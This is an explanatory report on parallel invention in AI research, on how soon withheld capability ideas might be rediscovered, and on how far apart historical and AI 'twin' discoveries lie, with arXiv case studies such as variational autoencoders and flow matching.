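# Parallel Invention in AI Research: How Soon Is an Idea Rediscovered, and Does Withholding It Delay Anyone?

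## What is a parallel invention, and what is claimed about its timing?

In 2026 two research teams solved the same problem in quantum cryptography three hours apart, according to The Decoder's *Two teams solved the same quantum crypto problem using GPT-5.6*. Both teams used the same AI model but took different approaches, and they have since considered merging their papers.

A parallel invention occurs when two or more groups reach the same idea independently. Historians of science call this multiple discovery. The standard examples are Newton and Leibniz, who each developed calculus, and Darwin and Wallace, who each worked out evolution by natural selection. It happens often enough in AI research that papers and conferences have a standard label, "concurrent work", for similar work that appeared at nearly the same time.

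The timing matters to people deciding whether to publish. Researchers in AI safety, who try to keep AI systems from causing harm, sometimes find a method that would also make those systems more powerful. *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?* considers this problem for the study of what goes on inside neural networks, and concludes that it has no general answer. The decision would be easy if withholding a method delayed nobody. The argument for this is that several groups always seem to have the same idea at about the same time, so someone else will soon find the method too.

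### Terms

A capability idea is a method or insight that would make AI systems more able, or cheaper to train or run. One example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate a model's answers and training then pushes the model towards answers that would earn high ratings. A capability idea can also be an insight about existing techniques. In Dwarkesh Patel's interview *Ilya Sutskever* (2023), Sutskever, then chief scientist of OpenAI, said the most fundamental advance of deep learning was the discovery that a big neural network, trained with the standard algorithm, can do a great many things. The network and the algorithm were both old, but almost no one had believed the combination would work.

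The idea is separate from the artifacts that carry it, such as code, trained models and data. Someone who steals a trained model can run it without understanding the ideas behind it, and a rival who hears an idea still has to write the code and gather the data. Some ideas hardly transfer. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) mentions innovations that are specific to one firm's combination of models, hardware and surrounding software, and a leak of one of those might not help anyone else much.

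In a hypothetical case, group A has a capability idea in January and posts a paper on it in June. Group B, unaware of A's work, has the same idea in May and posts its own paper in August. The two papers are twins. The *gap*, the observed time between the first and second twin, is two months based on the posting dates. It would be four months based on when the groups recorded the idea in their notebooks, but outsiders seldom see those.

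The *disclosure window* is the period after a first discovery in which others can still reach the idea without having heard of it. A's window opens in January and closes in June, or a little later for people who are slow to read the paper. Windows vary widely between fields. New Things Under the Sun's *How common is independent discovery?* notes that US patent applications generally stay confidential for at least 18 months after filing. An AI researcher who posts her paper the week she finishes it, by contrast, leaves almost no window.

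Now suppose there is no group B, and a group C would have found the idea three years after A. C reads A's paper in June and moves on to something else. The idea is recorded as a *singleton*, a discovery for which we know of only one independent discoverer. The *wait*, the time until someone else would find the idea if A never disclosed it, was three years. Nobody can observe that wait, because C read A's paper before it could find the idea independently. The *rediscovery rate* expresses the same quantity as a chance per year.

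*Examples of highly counterfactual discoveries* proposes Claude Shannon's information theory as a discovery that nobody else was close to making. A commenter there objected that such a singleton is hard to verify unless the world ignored it for a long time, as it ignored Mendel's laws of heredity. Shannon may have had close competitors who never got the chance to publish.

*Withholding* an idea means deciding not to publish or share it, either temporarily or permanently. The *counterfactual delay* is how much later a capability arrives because the idea was withheld.

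### Independent, copied or prompted

When two groups have the same idea, one may have read the other's paper, hired someone who knew, or received a leak. It may also have seen that the idea works and set out to reproduce it. This last case is *prompted replication*, and people easily mistake it for parallel invention because the followers often have to work out the method themselves.

*Model capabilities and four minute mile* compares parallel invention in AI to the four-minute mile. Nobody ran a mile in under four minutes until Roger Bannister did in 1954, and five more runners managed it in the next two years. The paper's AI example is o1, OpenAI's first "reasoning" model, which works through a problem at length before answering. Several other developers, both closed and open, released reasoning models soon after. Their speed is good evidence of how long a lead lasts once others know that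 something is possible. It is much weaker evidence of how long they would have taken if OpenAI had never shown anyone o1, and a researcher who withholds an idea also withholds the evidence that it works.

Even apparent parallel inventions in the published record need checking. *Uncovering simultaneous breakthroughs with a robust measure of disruptiveness* (2025), a physics study, used citation patterns to flag papers that later researchers treat almost interchangeably. The researchers then checked 80 of the most cited candidates by hand and judged 64 to be simultaneous discoveries. The authors acknowledged an independent counterpart in only 34 of these. In each of the other 30, the same authors had spread one finding over several publications.

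The cryptography case from 2026 raises a newer difficulty, because the teams put the problem to the same model. Two specialists told Peter Hall of *Scientific American* that the results appear convincing. The teams did not learn the answer from each other, so they made a parallel invention by the definition above, but sharing a model makes them less separate than Newton and Leibniz were. It also probably strengthens the case that others will find a result that one team withholds, at least for problems that anyone can type into the model.

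### How an AI idea becomes public

Most public AI ideas appear in papers. A researcher can post a preprint, a paper that has not yet passed peer review, and anyone can read it that day. Researchers also submit papers to conferences. *Catalyst Papers in Artificial Intelligence Research* (Huang, 2026) reports that submissions to the International Conference on Learning Representations, one of the field's main venues, grew from 489 in 2017 to 11,663 in 2025. The conference rejects roughly seven in ten, but rejected papers often stay public as preprints. In Huang's view, preprints have cut the time ideas take to spread through the field to months.

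Companies freely use ideas that others publish this way. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) lists 17 innovations for DeepSeek-V3, a language model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which had developed five of them. Even that share may be too high, since developers tend to cite their own work.

A product release reveals less. Customers learn that something is possible and can study how the product behaves, but the method may stay inside the company. Staff who change employers can take an unpublished method with them. In a dispute over the history of RLHF, a commenter claimed that by the time of ChatGPT only one other capabilities-focused lab, Anthropic, had built its own RLHF system. He did not count Anthropic as independent because so many of its staff had come from OpenAI.

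Some ideas take none of these routes. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* considers the possibility that a leading company keeps algorithmic innovations from the rest of the industry, and *On closed-door AI safety research* notes that a lab may withhold safety research because it wants the resulting capability boost for itself but not for its rivals. The date an idea was first published therefore shows only that someone had discovered it by then.

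### Three claims in one

The argument that withholding is pointless runs together three claims which need different evidence.

- The gap claim: known twins usually lie months apart.
- The wait claim: if the discoverer of any good idea kept it private, another group would find it within months.
- The no-delay claim: withholding therefore delays nobody.

*Twin Papers* (2022) used citations to pair computer-science papers and found that 84.8 percent of the pairs came out in the same calendar year or the next. When the researchers checked pairs more than five years apart, they found database errors, such as confusion between two papers with the same title. Calendar years are a coarse measure, though, since papers from January 2020 and December 2021 would count as only one year apart. *Position: Embracing Negative Results in Machine Learning* (2024) gives no figures but argues that so many people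 now work in the field that, even in specialised areas, they are bound to study the same problems and reach similar conclusions.

It is harder to find anyone who makes the wait claim in the strong form the argument needs, which covers any idea and puts the delay at months. Patel asked Sutskever how much later the deep learning revolution would have come if Sutskever, Geoffrey Hinton and a few other pioneers had never been born. Sutskever answered, "Maybe like a year delayed?" and, when pressed, said "a modest number of years maximum". He added that nobody can re-run the world. Paul Christiano, who worked on RLHF at OpenAI, wrote in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023) that it had become "increasingly overdetermined that people would have done it". He gave no timing more specific than sooner or later. New Things Under the Sun accepts a version of the claim for ideas whose importance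 people can see in advance, and rejects it for others.

A commenter on Christiano's post states the no-delay claim most clearly, arguing that if others would have developed RLHF anyway, Christiano's work on it must have been "net-neutral". *Examples of highly counterfactual discoveries* makes a more careful claim, that a discovery someone else would have made shortly afterwards "probably wasn't very counterfactually impactful". Christiano himself does not hold the no-delay claim. His wild guess was that his work at OpenAI had brought powerful AI closer by a few days.

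### Why short gaps do not imply short waits

A gap exists only when two groups both found an idea before either had heard of the other's work. An idea that only one group found has no gap, so averages of gaps exclude it, however long a second discovery would have taken. Once one group publishes, nearly everyone who could have made the discovery knows about it within months, so a group that would have made it three years later never appears in the data. Short gaps in the data therefore don't show that independent rediscovery is usually quick.

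So the gaps between parallel inventions in AI would be short whether the typical wait for rediscovery were four months or ten years. The length of the wait would instead affect how many ideas have a parallel invention at all.

Ideas with twins are also an unrepresentative sample. New Things Under the Sun argues that promising-looking problems attract many times more researchers than ordinary ones. Ideas that prove important only in hindsight attract few, and if the only scientist pursuing one gives up, it may be a long time before another starts. A safety researcher with an unpublished idea may not know which kind she has. If it is an obvious next step on a problem that every large lab is working on, someone else could well find it within months. The record of twins gives her no reason to expect rediscovery that soon if the idea came out of an odd line of work that no one else follows.

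This does not mean that waits for rediscovery are long. Singletons, discoveries made by only one person or group, are equally weak evidence of long waits, because rivals drop a project when they read that someone has finished it.

### Why short waits do not imply no delay

If the wait claim is true and another group would find the idea in six months, withholding it could delay the capability by up to six months. In the discussion under *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano replied to the commenter who called his work neutral, "Doing things sooner matters a lot." He thought this was the main kind of effect that anything has in most of science and engineering. A commenter on *Examples of highly counterfactual discoveries* gave a simple example of how such effects last. If each important discovery depends on the one before, and one arrives each year, then making this year's discovery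 a year early brings all the later ones forward by a year. Withholding an idea would likewise delay later discoveries, provided that they depend on it.

The no-delay claim also assumes that the second finder will publish. A company that finds the idea may keep it secret, leaving everyone else still waiting for the capability. Sutskever told Patel that because labs were publishing less, others would take longer to rediscover a promising direction.

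The delay can also be shorter than the wait, and the dispute over RLHF is mainly about whether it was. Christiano argued that imitation learning, in which a model learns to copy good examples, worked nearly as well for commercial purposes. If so, a year without RLHF would have set the industry back by far less than a year. His first critic replied that RLHF was the only substantial difference between ChatGPT and its predecessor GPT-3, and credited it with most of ChatGPT's success. They could disagree about this even if they agreed on when someone else would have invented RLHF.

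### The missing measurement

No published study appears to have measured the wait claim for AI. New Things Under the Sun explains that this is hard to measure in any field because the people capable of rediscovering something are also the most likely to have heard of it already. A direct test would need dated examples of capability ideas that their finders kept secret, and a record of when other groups reached each one.

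In *Can Large Language Models Reinvent Foundational Algorithms?*, Zhao, Luo and colleagues (2026) ran something like a controlled test of parallel invention, with language models in place of research groups. They used "unlearning", a procedure that suppresses a model's recall of chosen material, to make models forget well-known algorithms, then had them try to work the algorithms out from what they still knew. The models failed on nearly half. They tended to recover algorithms with a simple structure or a simple core idea, and to miss the less straightforward ones. Because unlearning may leave traces behind, the researchers treat the success rate as an approximate upper bound. The experiment cannot show how many months a rediscovery would take, because it measured only whether a model could reinvent an algorithm, and one model is a poor stand-in for thousands of competing researchers.

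## How often do scientists make the same discovery independently?

For a century, sociologists have been collecting cases of parallel invention, which the literature calls "multiples". William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published a list of nearly 150 in 1922, and Robert Merton worked from 264 in 1961. Dean Simonton later gathered 1,434, which took him a decade of searching by hand, according to *Is Science Inevitable?* (Li, Lin and Wu, 2025).

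### Lists of multiples

*Classics in Historiography of Science* quotes Merton's view that "all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples", meaning discoveries that more than one scientist makes independently. On this view, singletons, which only one scientist makes, are the cases that need special explanation. One of Merton's examples was Henry Cavendish, the eighteenth-century chemist and physicist. Many of Cavendish's discoveries remained unknown after his death, and other scientists made them again without access to his work.

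Merton (1963), in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, argued that a discovery becomes virtually inevitable when the necessary knowledge and tools exist and an appreciable number of investigators are paying attention to the problem. Because of the second condition, an idea that nobody is looking for may not be rediscovered soon, even on Merton's account.

Critics have objected that this view leaves singletons unexplained, as *Final Multiple Discovery* (2026) notes. Merton could reply that publication stopped others before they made the same discovery. That may well be true in many cases, but he could say the same of any singleton, which makes his claim very hard to refute.

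Merton's multiples also included cases where a scientist unknowingly repeated something that another had found years before. *Some Comments on Multiple Discovery in Mathematics* (Whitty, 2014) discusses a much longer gap. Pappus found two theorems about areas and volumes around AD 300, and Paul Guldin and others found them again, apparently independently, in the early seventeenth century. A list that mixes nearly simultaneous discoveries with rediscoveries made 1,300 years later does not show how long the typical gap is.

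It is also hard to decide which discoveries belong on a list. Michaël Bikard, writing in INSEAD Knowledge's *Innovation Plucked from the Zeitgeist*, recalls that critics harshly criticised Ogburn and Thomas for being vague about this. Two people may reach the same idea by different routes and describe it in different words. *Convergent Discovery of Critical Phenomena Mathematics Across Disciplines* (2026) surveys fields that developed mathematics for critical points, where a system tips from one kind of behaviour into another. Between six and twelve of these fields did so independently, depending on how strictly one defines independence. Machine learning is among the six clearest cases. The lists may also leave out genuine multiples. Whitty says mathematicians tend to overlook simultaneous discoveries because they consider priority disputes to be in poor taste.

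Even a perfect list of multiple discoveries would not show how often they happen, as New Things Under the Sun points out, because nobody compiling one also counted the discoveries that only one person made. Simonton's 1,434 multiples span more than six centuries. They would be a large share of a few thousand great discoveries but a negligible share of the 40 million journal articles in the database that Li and colleagues used.

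### How many multiples would chance produce?

Merton took multiples as a sign that discoveries are inevitable. Simonton explored a different explanation, in which multiples arise by chance. If many scientists each have a small, independent probability of making a particular discovery, the number who succeed roughly follows a Poisson distribution. When the average number of discoverers is λ, the probability of exactly *k* discoverers is λ^k e^(−λ) / k!.

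In a Poisson model where each possible discovery has one discoverer on average (λ = 1), 37 percent of possible discoveries are made by nobody, 37 percent by one scientist, and 26 percent by two or more. About 42 percent of the discoveries that are made would then be multiples. That would look like strong support for Merton, even though more than a third of possible discoveries would have no discoverer.

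Simonton called the undiscovered ones "nulltons". He simulated six versions of the model, adding complications such as scientists telling one another about their successes and failures. The versions predicted similar numbers of discoveries with two discoverers, three discoverers and so on, but different numbers of nulltons. So even with a complete record of multiples, we could not tell how many ideas would have gone unfound if their one discoverer had kept quiet.

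The Poisson model fits badly. Li and colleagues compared it with Merton's cases, Simonton's cases, a set of protein structures and a set of their own. In all four, far more discoveries had a large number of independent discoverers than the model predicts. The most likely reason is that a single λ cannot describe all of science, because some problems have dozens of groups working on them and many others have one or none.

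### Counts with a denominator

A better approach is to start with a whole population of projects, papers or patents and look for the duplicates in it.

In the spring of 1966, Warren Hagstrom surveyed 1,947 academic mathematicians, physicists, chemists and biologists, asking whether anyone had ever beaten them to a result. Of these, 63 percent said it had happened at least once, and 16 percent said more than once. But only 1.2 percent said it had already happened on their current project. New Things Under the Sun, which reviews most of the studies in this group, assumes that the average respondent was halfway through a project, which gives a risk of roughly 2.5 percent per project.

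The two results are more compatible than they look. At 2.5 percent per project, a scientist would need about 40 projects to have a 63 percent chance of losing at least one race. Hagstrom had to rely on respondents to judge whether a rival's result was the same as theirs. His 1.2 percent may also be too low, since a scientist who abandons a project after losing the race will probably not describe it as current.

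Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein studied structural biology, where the records are much better. Structural biologists work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins, and they normally deposit a finished model in the Protein Data Bank when they submit a paper. The deposit usually stays confidential until publication, so it gives a date for finished work that rivals could not see, which most studies of parallel invention lack. Hill and Stein found that 2.9 percent of proteins had more than one independent discoverer between 1999 and 2017.

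This is probably the most trustworthy figure available, though it has errors in both directions. Hill and Stein counted teams working on closely related proteins as having the same idea, so some of their pairs are not strictly duplicates. But they missed teams that gave up halfway through after hearing about a rival's result, because those teams left no deposit. The figure also depends on how long the field waits to publish. If structural biologists waited another year, more rivals would finish in time and the share of twins would rise, even if everyone worked at the same speed.

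In *Quantifying simultaneous innovations in evolutionary medicine*, Painter, van der Wouden and colleagues (2020) studied 6,456 papers by people interested in evolutionary medicine, a field that applies evolutionary biology to health and disease. They looked for technical words that first appeared in these papers between 2007 and 2011. According to New Things Under the Sun, 3,488 new words appeared again in at least one later year, and 197 of those (5.6 percent) had appeared in more than one paper in their first year.

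Painter and colleagues examined five words that went on to appear in every later year: metabolites, chromatin, triglyceride, epigenome and exome. Twenty-two papers had introduced them. After checking for shared authors and for citations between the papers, the researchers judged 19 to be independent. (Four of the epigenome papers came from overlapping teams, so they counted as one.)

The papers may be independent, but their discoveries are hardly the same. One of the five that introduced "triglyceride" is about the maturation of rats' lungs, and another is about diet and metabolic syndrome in Samoan adults. Painter and colleagues say openly that by "innovation" they mean the arrival of a concept in evolutionary medicine. All five words were already in use elsewhere in science. This is reasonable to study, but the 5.6 percent is not an estimate of how often scientists make the same discovery.

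When later authors keep citing the same two papers side by side, within one set of brackets, Bikard infers that they credit both with the same discovery. His program found 10,927 such pairs among the 29.3 million papers in PubMed, a database of biomedical research, or about one pair for every 2,700 papers.

The true rate must be higher, because most papers could never have qualified. Each twin had to have at least five citations, and Bikard needed the full text of at least three papers that cited both. Nobody seems to know how many papers meet these conditions. If one in ten does, there is a pair for every 270 eligible papers, or one for every 27 if only one in a hundred does.

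Bikard's pairs also show a problem with using publication dates to measure the time between discoveries. Many of the pairs appeared back to back in the same issue of a journal, which is a way for editors to let both teams share the credit. The publication dates are then identical, even though one team may have had the idea a year before the other.

The lowest figure comes from patents. Until 2013 the United States awarded a patent to the first person to invent something, not the first to apply. When two groups applied for the same invention, the patent office opened a proceeding called an interference to determine who had invented it first. Ganguli, Lin and Reynolds collected all 1,329 interference decisions from 1998 to 2014. New Things Under the Sun compares these with about 6.3 million successful applications from roughly the same years, which gives a rate of 0.02 percent.

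That calculation may overcount because it treats every interference as a true parallel invention, even though some ended in a settlement that left the question open. But it also omits any conflict that never reached a decision and any inventor who did not apply for a patent.

A different patent measure gives a much larger number. Cotropia and Schwartz found that, of 1.4 million US patents issued between 1999 and 2007, examiners used about 14 percent over the following decade as grounds for rejecting a later application as not new. Many of these overlaps were partial, because applicants often claim too much at first and then narrow the claim. New Things Under the Sun estimates that at most 8 percent of the patents were fully reinvented within the decade, but puts little weight on that estimate. Some of the later applicants may have been copying, and other people who could have reinvented the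 technology may have found the patent in a search and stopped.

Lück and colleagues tested how much of this duplication comes from inventors not knowing about earlier work. Around 2000, the US patent office began publishing most applications 18 months after filing instead of keeping them secret until the patent was issued. Applications that overlapped with earlier, still-pending ones then fell by 5 to 15 percent. So secrecy had caused some reinvention, but most of the overlap continued even when inventors could look up the earlier applications.

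Excluding the new words, estimates of simultaneous discovery range from 0.02 percent of patents to about 3 percent of protein structures. Most scientific work seems not to be duplicated in this way. The estimates include only rivals who finished before the first result became public, so they are not rediscovery rates.

### Important problems attract more rivals

An average over all of science includes many results that few people wanted. In a second study of protein structures, Hill and Stein asked whether the more valuable structures attract more rivals.

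They predicted how many citations each structure would receive, using only facts a scientist could have known before starting work, such as how many papers had already appeared on the protein and whether it occurs in humans. Proteins with higher predicted citations had far more groups working on them. The most popular cluster of related proteins had almost 50 times as many submissions as the median cluster.

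Using predictions avoids a problem with citation counts, which may be higher in crowded areas because more people are there to cite the papers or because a race itself attracts attention. The raw counts show the same pattern, however. Papers on proteins with several discoverers averaged 26 citations in five years, against 17 for papers on proteins with one.

The other studies support this, though less clearly. In Hagstrom's survey, scientists with more citations were more likely to have been beaten to a discovery at some point, even after he allowed for how many papers they had written. Cotropia and Schwartz found that valuable patents were more likely to block a later application. They judged value by signs such as whether the owner kept paying renewal fees and whether the patent went to court.

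So the 2.9 percent average would badly understate the competition for an obviously valuable structure, and it probably overstates the competition for an obscure one.

### Do breakthroughs come in multiples?

If rivals gather around important problems, more than one team should independently make the same discovery more often for breakthroughs than for ordinary papers. Li and colleagues conclude that this is so, and in their subtitle they describe breakthroughs as "Multiple, Not Singular". They base this on the disruption index, a standard measure of whether a paper replaces the work it builds on.

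To calculate the index for a paper, one sorts later papers into three groups. Let F be the number that cite the paper but none of its references, B the number that cite both, and R the number that cite only the references. The index is

D = (F − B) / (F + B + R).

A score near 1 means later researchers cite the new paper but not its sources. A negative score means they usually cite both. Li and colleagues argue that a high score mainly shows that a paper has displaced its most cited reference, the way light bulbs displaced candles. Two high-scoring papers count as twins if they displaced the same reference.

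The researchers applied this to 12,564 papers from 1900 to 2020 that had at least 100 citations and a score above 0.2. One of their examples, that of Alonzo Church and Alan Turing, is convincing. In 1936 and 1937, each reworked Kurt Gödel's 1931 results into a theory of what can be computed, Church with a formal notation called the lambda calculus and Turing with an imaginary machine.

However, two discoveries that displace the same paper are not necessarily close in time. Li and colleagues describe no limit on the number of years between twins. In their list of breakthroughs, Edward Lorenz's 1963 paper on chaos displaced a 1916 paper by Lord Rayleigh. If another paper had displaced Rayleigh's in 1930, it and Lorenz's would apparently qualify as a multiple despite being 33 years apart.

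It does not show independence either, because the later author may have read the earlier paper, and Li and colleagues describe no check for this. They present Rosalind Franklin and Raymond Gosling's 1953 paper as proposing the double helix independently of James Watson and Francis Crick's paper, but Watson and Crick had seen X-ray evidence from Franklin's work before they finished their model.

Some evidence supports the weaker claim that a paper and the reference it displaces concern the same subject. Among the top 2 percent of papers by disruption score, 62 percent shared a field label with their most cited reference, compared with 1.5 percent expected from random pairing. But a field label can be as broad as "molecular biology", which covers thousands of different discoveries.

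A paper also scores lower on the index if it cites its twin, because every later paper that cites both then counts in its group B. Kim, Kojaku and Ahn illustrate this in *Measuring Disruption and Simultaneous Discoveries* with the mechanism that gives elementary particles their mass. François Englert and Robert Brout published it in 1964, and Peter Higgs published his own version a few weeks later. Kim and colleagues calculate that the first paper scores 0.15 and Higgs's scores −0.27. Neither would pass the 0.2 threshold that Li and colleagues used, so one of the best-known parallel discoveries in physics would be missing from their data.

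Li and colleagues also do not report what share of their 12,564 breakthroughs had a twin, though the claim in their subtitle depends on it. They mention 624 multiples. If these were mostly groups of two or three papers, they would account for only 10 to 15 percent of the total. That would be well above the 2.9 percent for proteins, but most breakthroughs would still be singletons.

Kim and colleagues designed their method partly to avoid the problem with mutual citations. Their program takes random walks through the whole citation network, forwards and backwards in time. From these it gives each paper two sets of coordinates, the first summarising the work the paper drew on and the second the work that followed from it. If two papers have nearly identical second sets, they sent later research in the same direction, and the program flags them as a possible simultaneous discovery.

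It flagged 18,417 pairs. According to the project's website, these come from the entire Web of Science, from which the team used 54.9 million papers. But the preprint of *Uncovering simultaneous breakthroughs with a robust measure of disruptiveness* describes a search of physics journals only, and the team's physics collection has just 644,000 papers. The rate could therefore be one pair for every 3,000 papers or one for every 35, so it would be unwise to derive a frequency from this study.

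The hand check described earlier is more informative, because many of the pairs it confirmed were one team's finding spread over several papers. The website's table of famous examples also mixes independent discoveries of the same thing with other pairs. Higgs belongs there, and so do David Baltimore and the team of Howard Temin and Satoshi Mizutani, who separately reported in 1970 that some viruses copy RNA into DNA. But the table also pairs Steven Weinberg's 1967 model of particle forces with a paper Sheldon Glashow published six years earlier, and it pairs "Discovery of a narrow resonance" with "Discovery of a second narrow resonance", although the two papers announced different particles.

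A search for twin discoveries finds the crowded frontiers and misses discoveries that one person made alone, so its results can't be generalized to all breakthroughs. *Artificial Intelligence and the New Science of Culture* (2026) cites Kim and colleagues and argues that the existence of twins implies that breakthroughs are "the predictable intersection" of many minds at the same crowded frontier. That describes the Higgs mechanism rather well, but not necessarily breakthroughs in general.

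### Discoveries without a near rival

Kim and colleagues' table may include one of those. In 1964 Pierre Hohenberg and Walter Kohn published the basis of density functional theory, now a standard way to calculate how electrons behave in molecules and solids. The table lists a 1965 paper as its twin, but Kohn co-wrote that paper too.

*The survival of scientific stylization* (Shu and Pan, 2023) compared the texts of papers with their closest counterparts from the same field and year, and found Hohenberg and Kohn's paper relatively isolated from the other work of 1964. This is only suggestive, because published texts don't show whether a rival had an unfinished draft.

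Better evidence comes from ideas that were published but that later researchers failed to notice. An unnoticed publication does not stop others from finding the idea independently, so the time until the next discovery gives some indication of how long the world would have waited without the first. *Re-inventing Willis* gives several examples. Irénée-Jules Bienaymé and Antoine Augustin Cournot worked out the mathematics of branching processes, which can describe whether a family name will die out, between 1845 and 1847. The next discoverers it lists are Francis Galton and Henry Watson, who began in 1873. In 1955, Herbert Simon published a model that explains why a few words become much more common than the rest, and a few cities much larger. The next listed discovery of the same process came in 1992, and Albert-László Barabási and Réka Albert found it again in 1999.

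These intervals of 26 and 37 years could be too long, because someone may have had the idea in between without any historian noticing. People who knew Simon's paper also had no reason to rediscover it. When scientists overlook an idea for decades, it is usually because few of them were looking for it, so we can learn little from these intervals about a problem that many groups are racing to solve.

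## How far apart in time are parallel inventions in AI?

Most AI researchers post their papers on arXiv, a free online repository that dates every version, so anyone can count the gap between AI twins in days. The count should use the first versions, because a paper can be revised for years. Kingma and Welling (2013) posted *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes* on 20 December 2013, were on the fourth version a week later, and were still revising it in 2022.

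Even the date a paper was first posted can mislead. OpenAI announced CLIP, a model that learns to match images with captions, on 5 January 2021, but didn't post the paper to arXiv until 26 February. A Google group posted ALIGN, which works in much the same way, on 11 February. That was 15 days before the CLIP paper but 37 days after the announcement, and we can't tell from either gap when anyone had the idea.

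### Variational autoencoders

Kingma and Welling's paper introduced the variational autoencoder, a neural network that learns to generate data such as images. It assumes that each image x comes from a short list of hidden numbers z. Training has to work out which z probably lies behind each x, and the exact calculation is usually impossible. The solution is to train a second network, the recognition model, to guess z from x. Training improves both networks together by raising a lower bound on the probability of the data:

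log p(x) ≥ E[log p(x|z)] − KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z)).

Here q(z|x) is the recognition model's estimate of the distribution of z given x, and E is the average over values of z drawn from it. The first term is high when z lets the network reconstruct the image. The second measures how much q(z|x) differs from the distribution assumed for z.

Backpropagation, the standard algorithm for working out how each adjustable number in a network should change, cannot pass through z because z is a random draw. The trick is to write z = μ + σε, where ε is random noise from a fixed distribution and the network produces only μ and σ. The noise is now an outside input, and backpropagation can pass through the remaining arithmetic to μ and σ.

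*Stochastic Backpropagation and Approximate Inference in Deep Generative Models* (Rezende, Mohamed and Wierstra, 2014) described the same combination of a recognition model, a lower bound and a way to send gradients through random variables. It was posted on 16 January 2014, 27 days after Kingma and Welling posted theirs. Rezende and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, presented the method as a way to train deep generative models, while Kingma and Welling, in Amsterdam, presented it as a general algorithm for inference. In a later version of their paper, Kingma and Welling said the DeepMind team had developed its work independently.

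### The Gumbel-softmax and Concrete distributions

The noise trick works for continuous quantities, but not for a choice between categories, such as which of ten digits an image shows. Two groups solved this in November 2016 with the same formula. It starts from an old method of drawing a category at random. If category i has probability π_i, the method adds a random number g_i from a Gumbel distribution to log π_i, then picks the category with the highest total. This gives exactly the right probabilities, but picking the highest total is an abrupt step with no useful gradient.

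Jang, Gu and Poole (2016), in *Categorical Reparameterization with Gumbel-Softmax*, replaced that step with a smooth approximation:

y_i = exp((log π_i + g_i)/τ) / Σ_j exp((log π_j + g_j)/τ).

The result is a blend of categories that approaches a single choice as the "temperature" τ falls towards zero.

*The Concrete Distribution* (2016) proposed the same distribution under the name "Concrete", short for "continuous relaxation of discrete". Its first version is dated 2 November, a day before the Gumbel-softmax paper. Jang and colleagues also offered a variant that picks a single category when the network runs but calculates the gradients from the smooth approximation. In a later version of their paper, they credit the other group with discovering the distribution independently.

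The gap was one day mostly because both groups submitted to the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), whose deadline that year was 4 November.

### Flow matching and its relatives

In September and October 2022, three groups posted a new way to train image generators. Their methods all mix an image x* with random noise ε:

x_t = α_t x* + σ_t ε.

In the simplest version, α_t = t and σ_t = 1 − t, so x_t moves in a straight line from pure noise at t = 0 to the image at t = 1, with velocity x* − ε. Researchers train a network to predict this velocity from x_t and t alone. To make a new image, they start from fresh noise and follow the predicted velocity.

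Three groups called their methods rectified flow, stochastic interpolants, and flow matching, respectively. *Text-to-Image Rectified Flow as Plug-and-Play Priors* (2024) describes them as "multiple concurrent works" that proposed one idea. *Diffusion Schrödinger Bridge Matching* (2023) shows that flow matching and the first round of rectified flow are equivalent when generation starts from standard Gaussian noise, as it usually does.

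The main difference is that rectified flow continues after the first round. In each further round, the trained model pairs each noise sample with the image it generates, then learns from those pairs. This straightens the paths, so a computer can follow them in fewer steps. *Stochastic Interpolants* (2023) proves that if the velocity has been learned perfectly, the straightened flow turns each noise sample into the same image as before, so the purpose of the extra rounds is speed. Flow matching covers a broad family of paths, including those of earlier diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise.

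If the rectified flow group had not published, the field would have had the shared training method 23 days later. It might not have had the straightening procedure, which neither of the other groups proposed. The gap between parallel inventions applies only to the ideas they share.

### Other short gaps

Two papers posted two days apart in May 2023 introduced a "tree of thought", in which a language model explores several partial solutions to a problem and backtracks from dead ends. Jieyi Long, who posted first, tested it on Sudoku. Shunyu Yao and colleagues tested it on arithmetic puzzles, crosswords and creative writing. Both papers extended the same well-known technique, chain-of-thought prompting, which makes the coincidence less surprising.

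Speculative decoding is a closer match. A language model normally generates one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, which is slow for a large model. In speculative decoding, a small model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them all at once. If the small model assigned a token probability q and the large model assigns it p, the system accepts the token with probability min(1, p/q). After a rejection, it draws a replacement from a corrected distribution. The final text has exactly the same statistics as text generated by the large model alone. Yaniv Leviathan and colleagues at Google posted the method in November 2022, and Charlie Chen and colleagues at DeepMind posted the same acceptance rule 64 days later. Google and DeepMind had the same parent company, but Leviathan's team later described DeepMind's version as independent.

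Sparse autoencoders, which break down a language model's internal activity into features people can interpret, are a more doubtful case of independent invention. Hoagy Cunningham and colleagues posted their results in September 2023, and Anthropic published its own 19 days later. But Lee Sharkey, one of Cunningham's co-authors, had published an interim report on the method with other colleagues in December 2022. Both groups could build on that report, so the 19-day gap is between two developments of an idea that was already public.

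In February 2025, two Chinese companies posted papers two days apart on how to reduce the computation language models need to read long texts. DeepSeek's Native Sparse Attention and Moonshot AI's MoBA both divide a text into blocks and let the model attend to only a few of them. MoBA chooses blocks with a simple score. DeepSeek's design also keeps a compressed summary of the text and a window of recent words. Moonshot said it was already using MoBA in its chatbot, Kimi, so it had the idea some unknown time before its paper appeared.

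Another cluster followed in late May 2025, when three groups proposed training a language model to reason by rewarding it for being confident in its answers, without checking whether the answers were right. Shivam Agarwal and colleagues posted their paper on 21 May, and the papers introducing the methods Intuitor and RENT followed on 26 and 28 May. The three groups measured confidence in somewhat different ways. Another deadline, for the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), had just passed on 15 May.

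| Idea | First posted | Last twin posted | Gap in days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variational autoencoder | 20 Dec 2013 | 16 Jan 2014 | 27 |
| Concrete and Gumbel-softmax distributions | 2 Nov 2016 | 3 Nov 2016 | 1 |
| Matching images with captions (ALIGN, CLIP) | 11 Feb 2021 | 26 Feb 2021 | 15 |
| Rectified flow, stochastic interpolants, flow matching | 7 Sep 2022 | 6 Oct 2022 | 29 |
| Speculative decoding | 30 Nov 2022 | 2 Feb 2023 | 64 |
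| Tree of thought | 15 May 2023 | 17 May 2023 | 2 |
| Sparse autoencoders on language models | 15 Sep 2023 | 4 Oct 2023 | 19 |
| Native Sparse Attention and MoBA | 16 Feb 2025 | 18 Feb 2025 | 2 |
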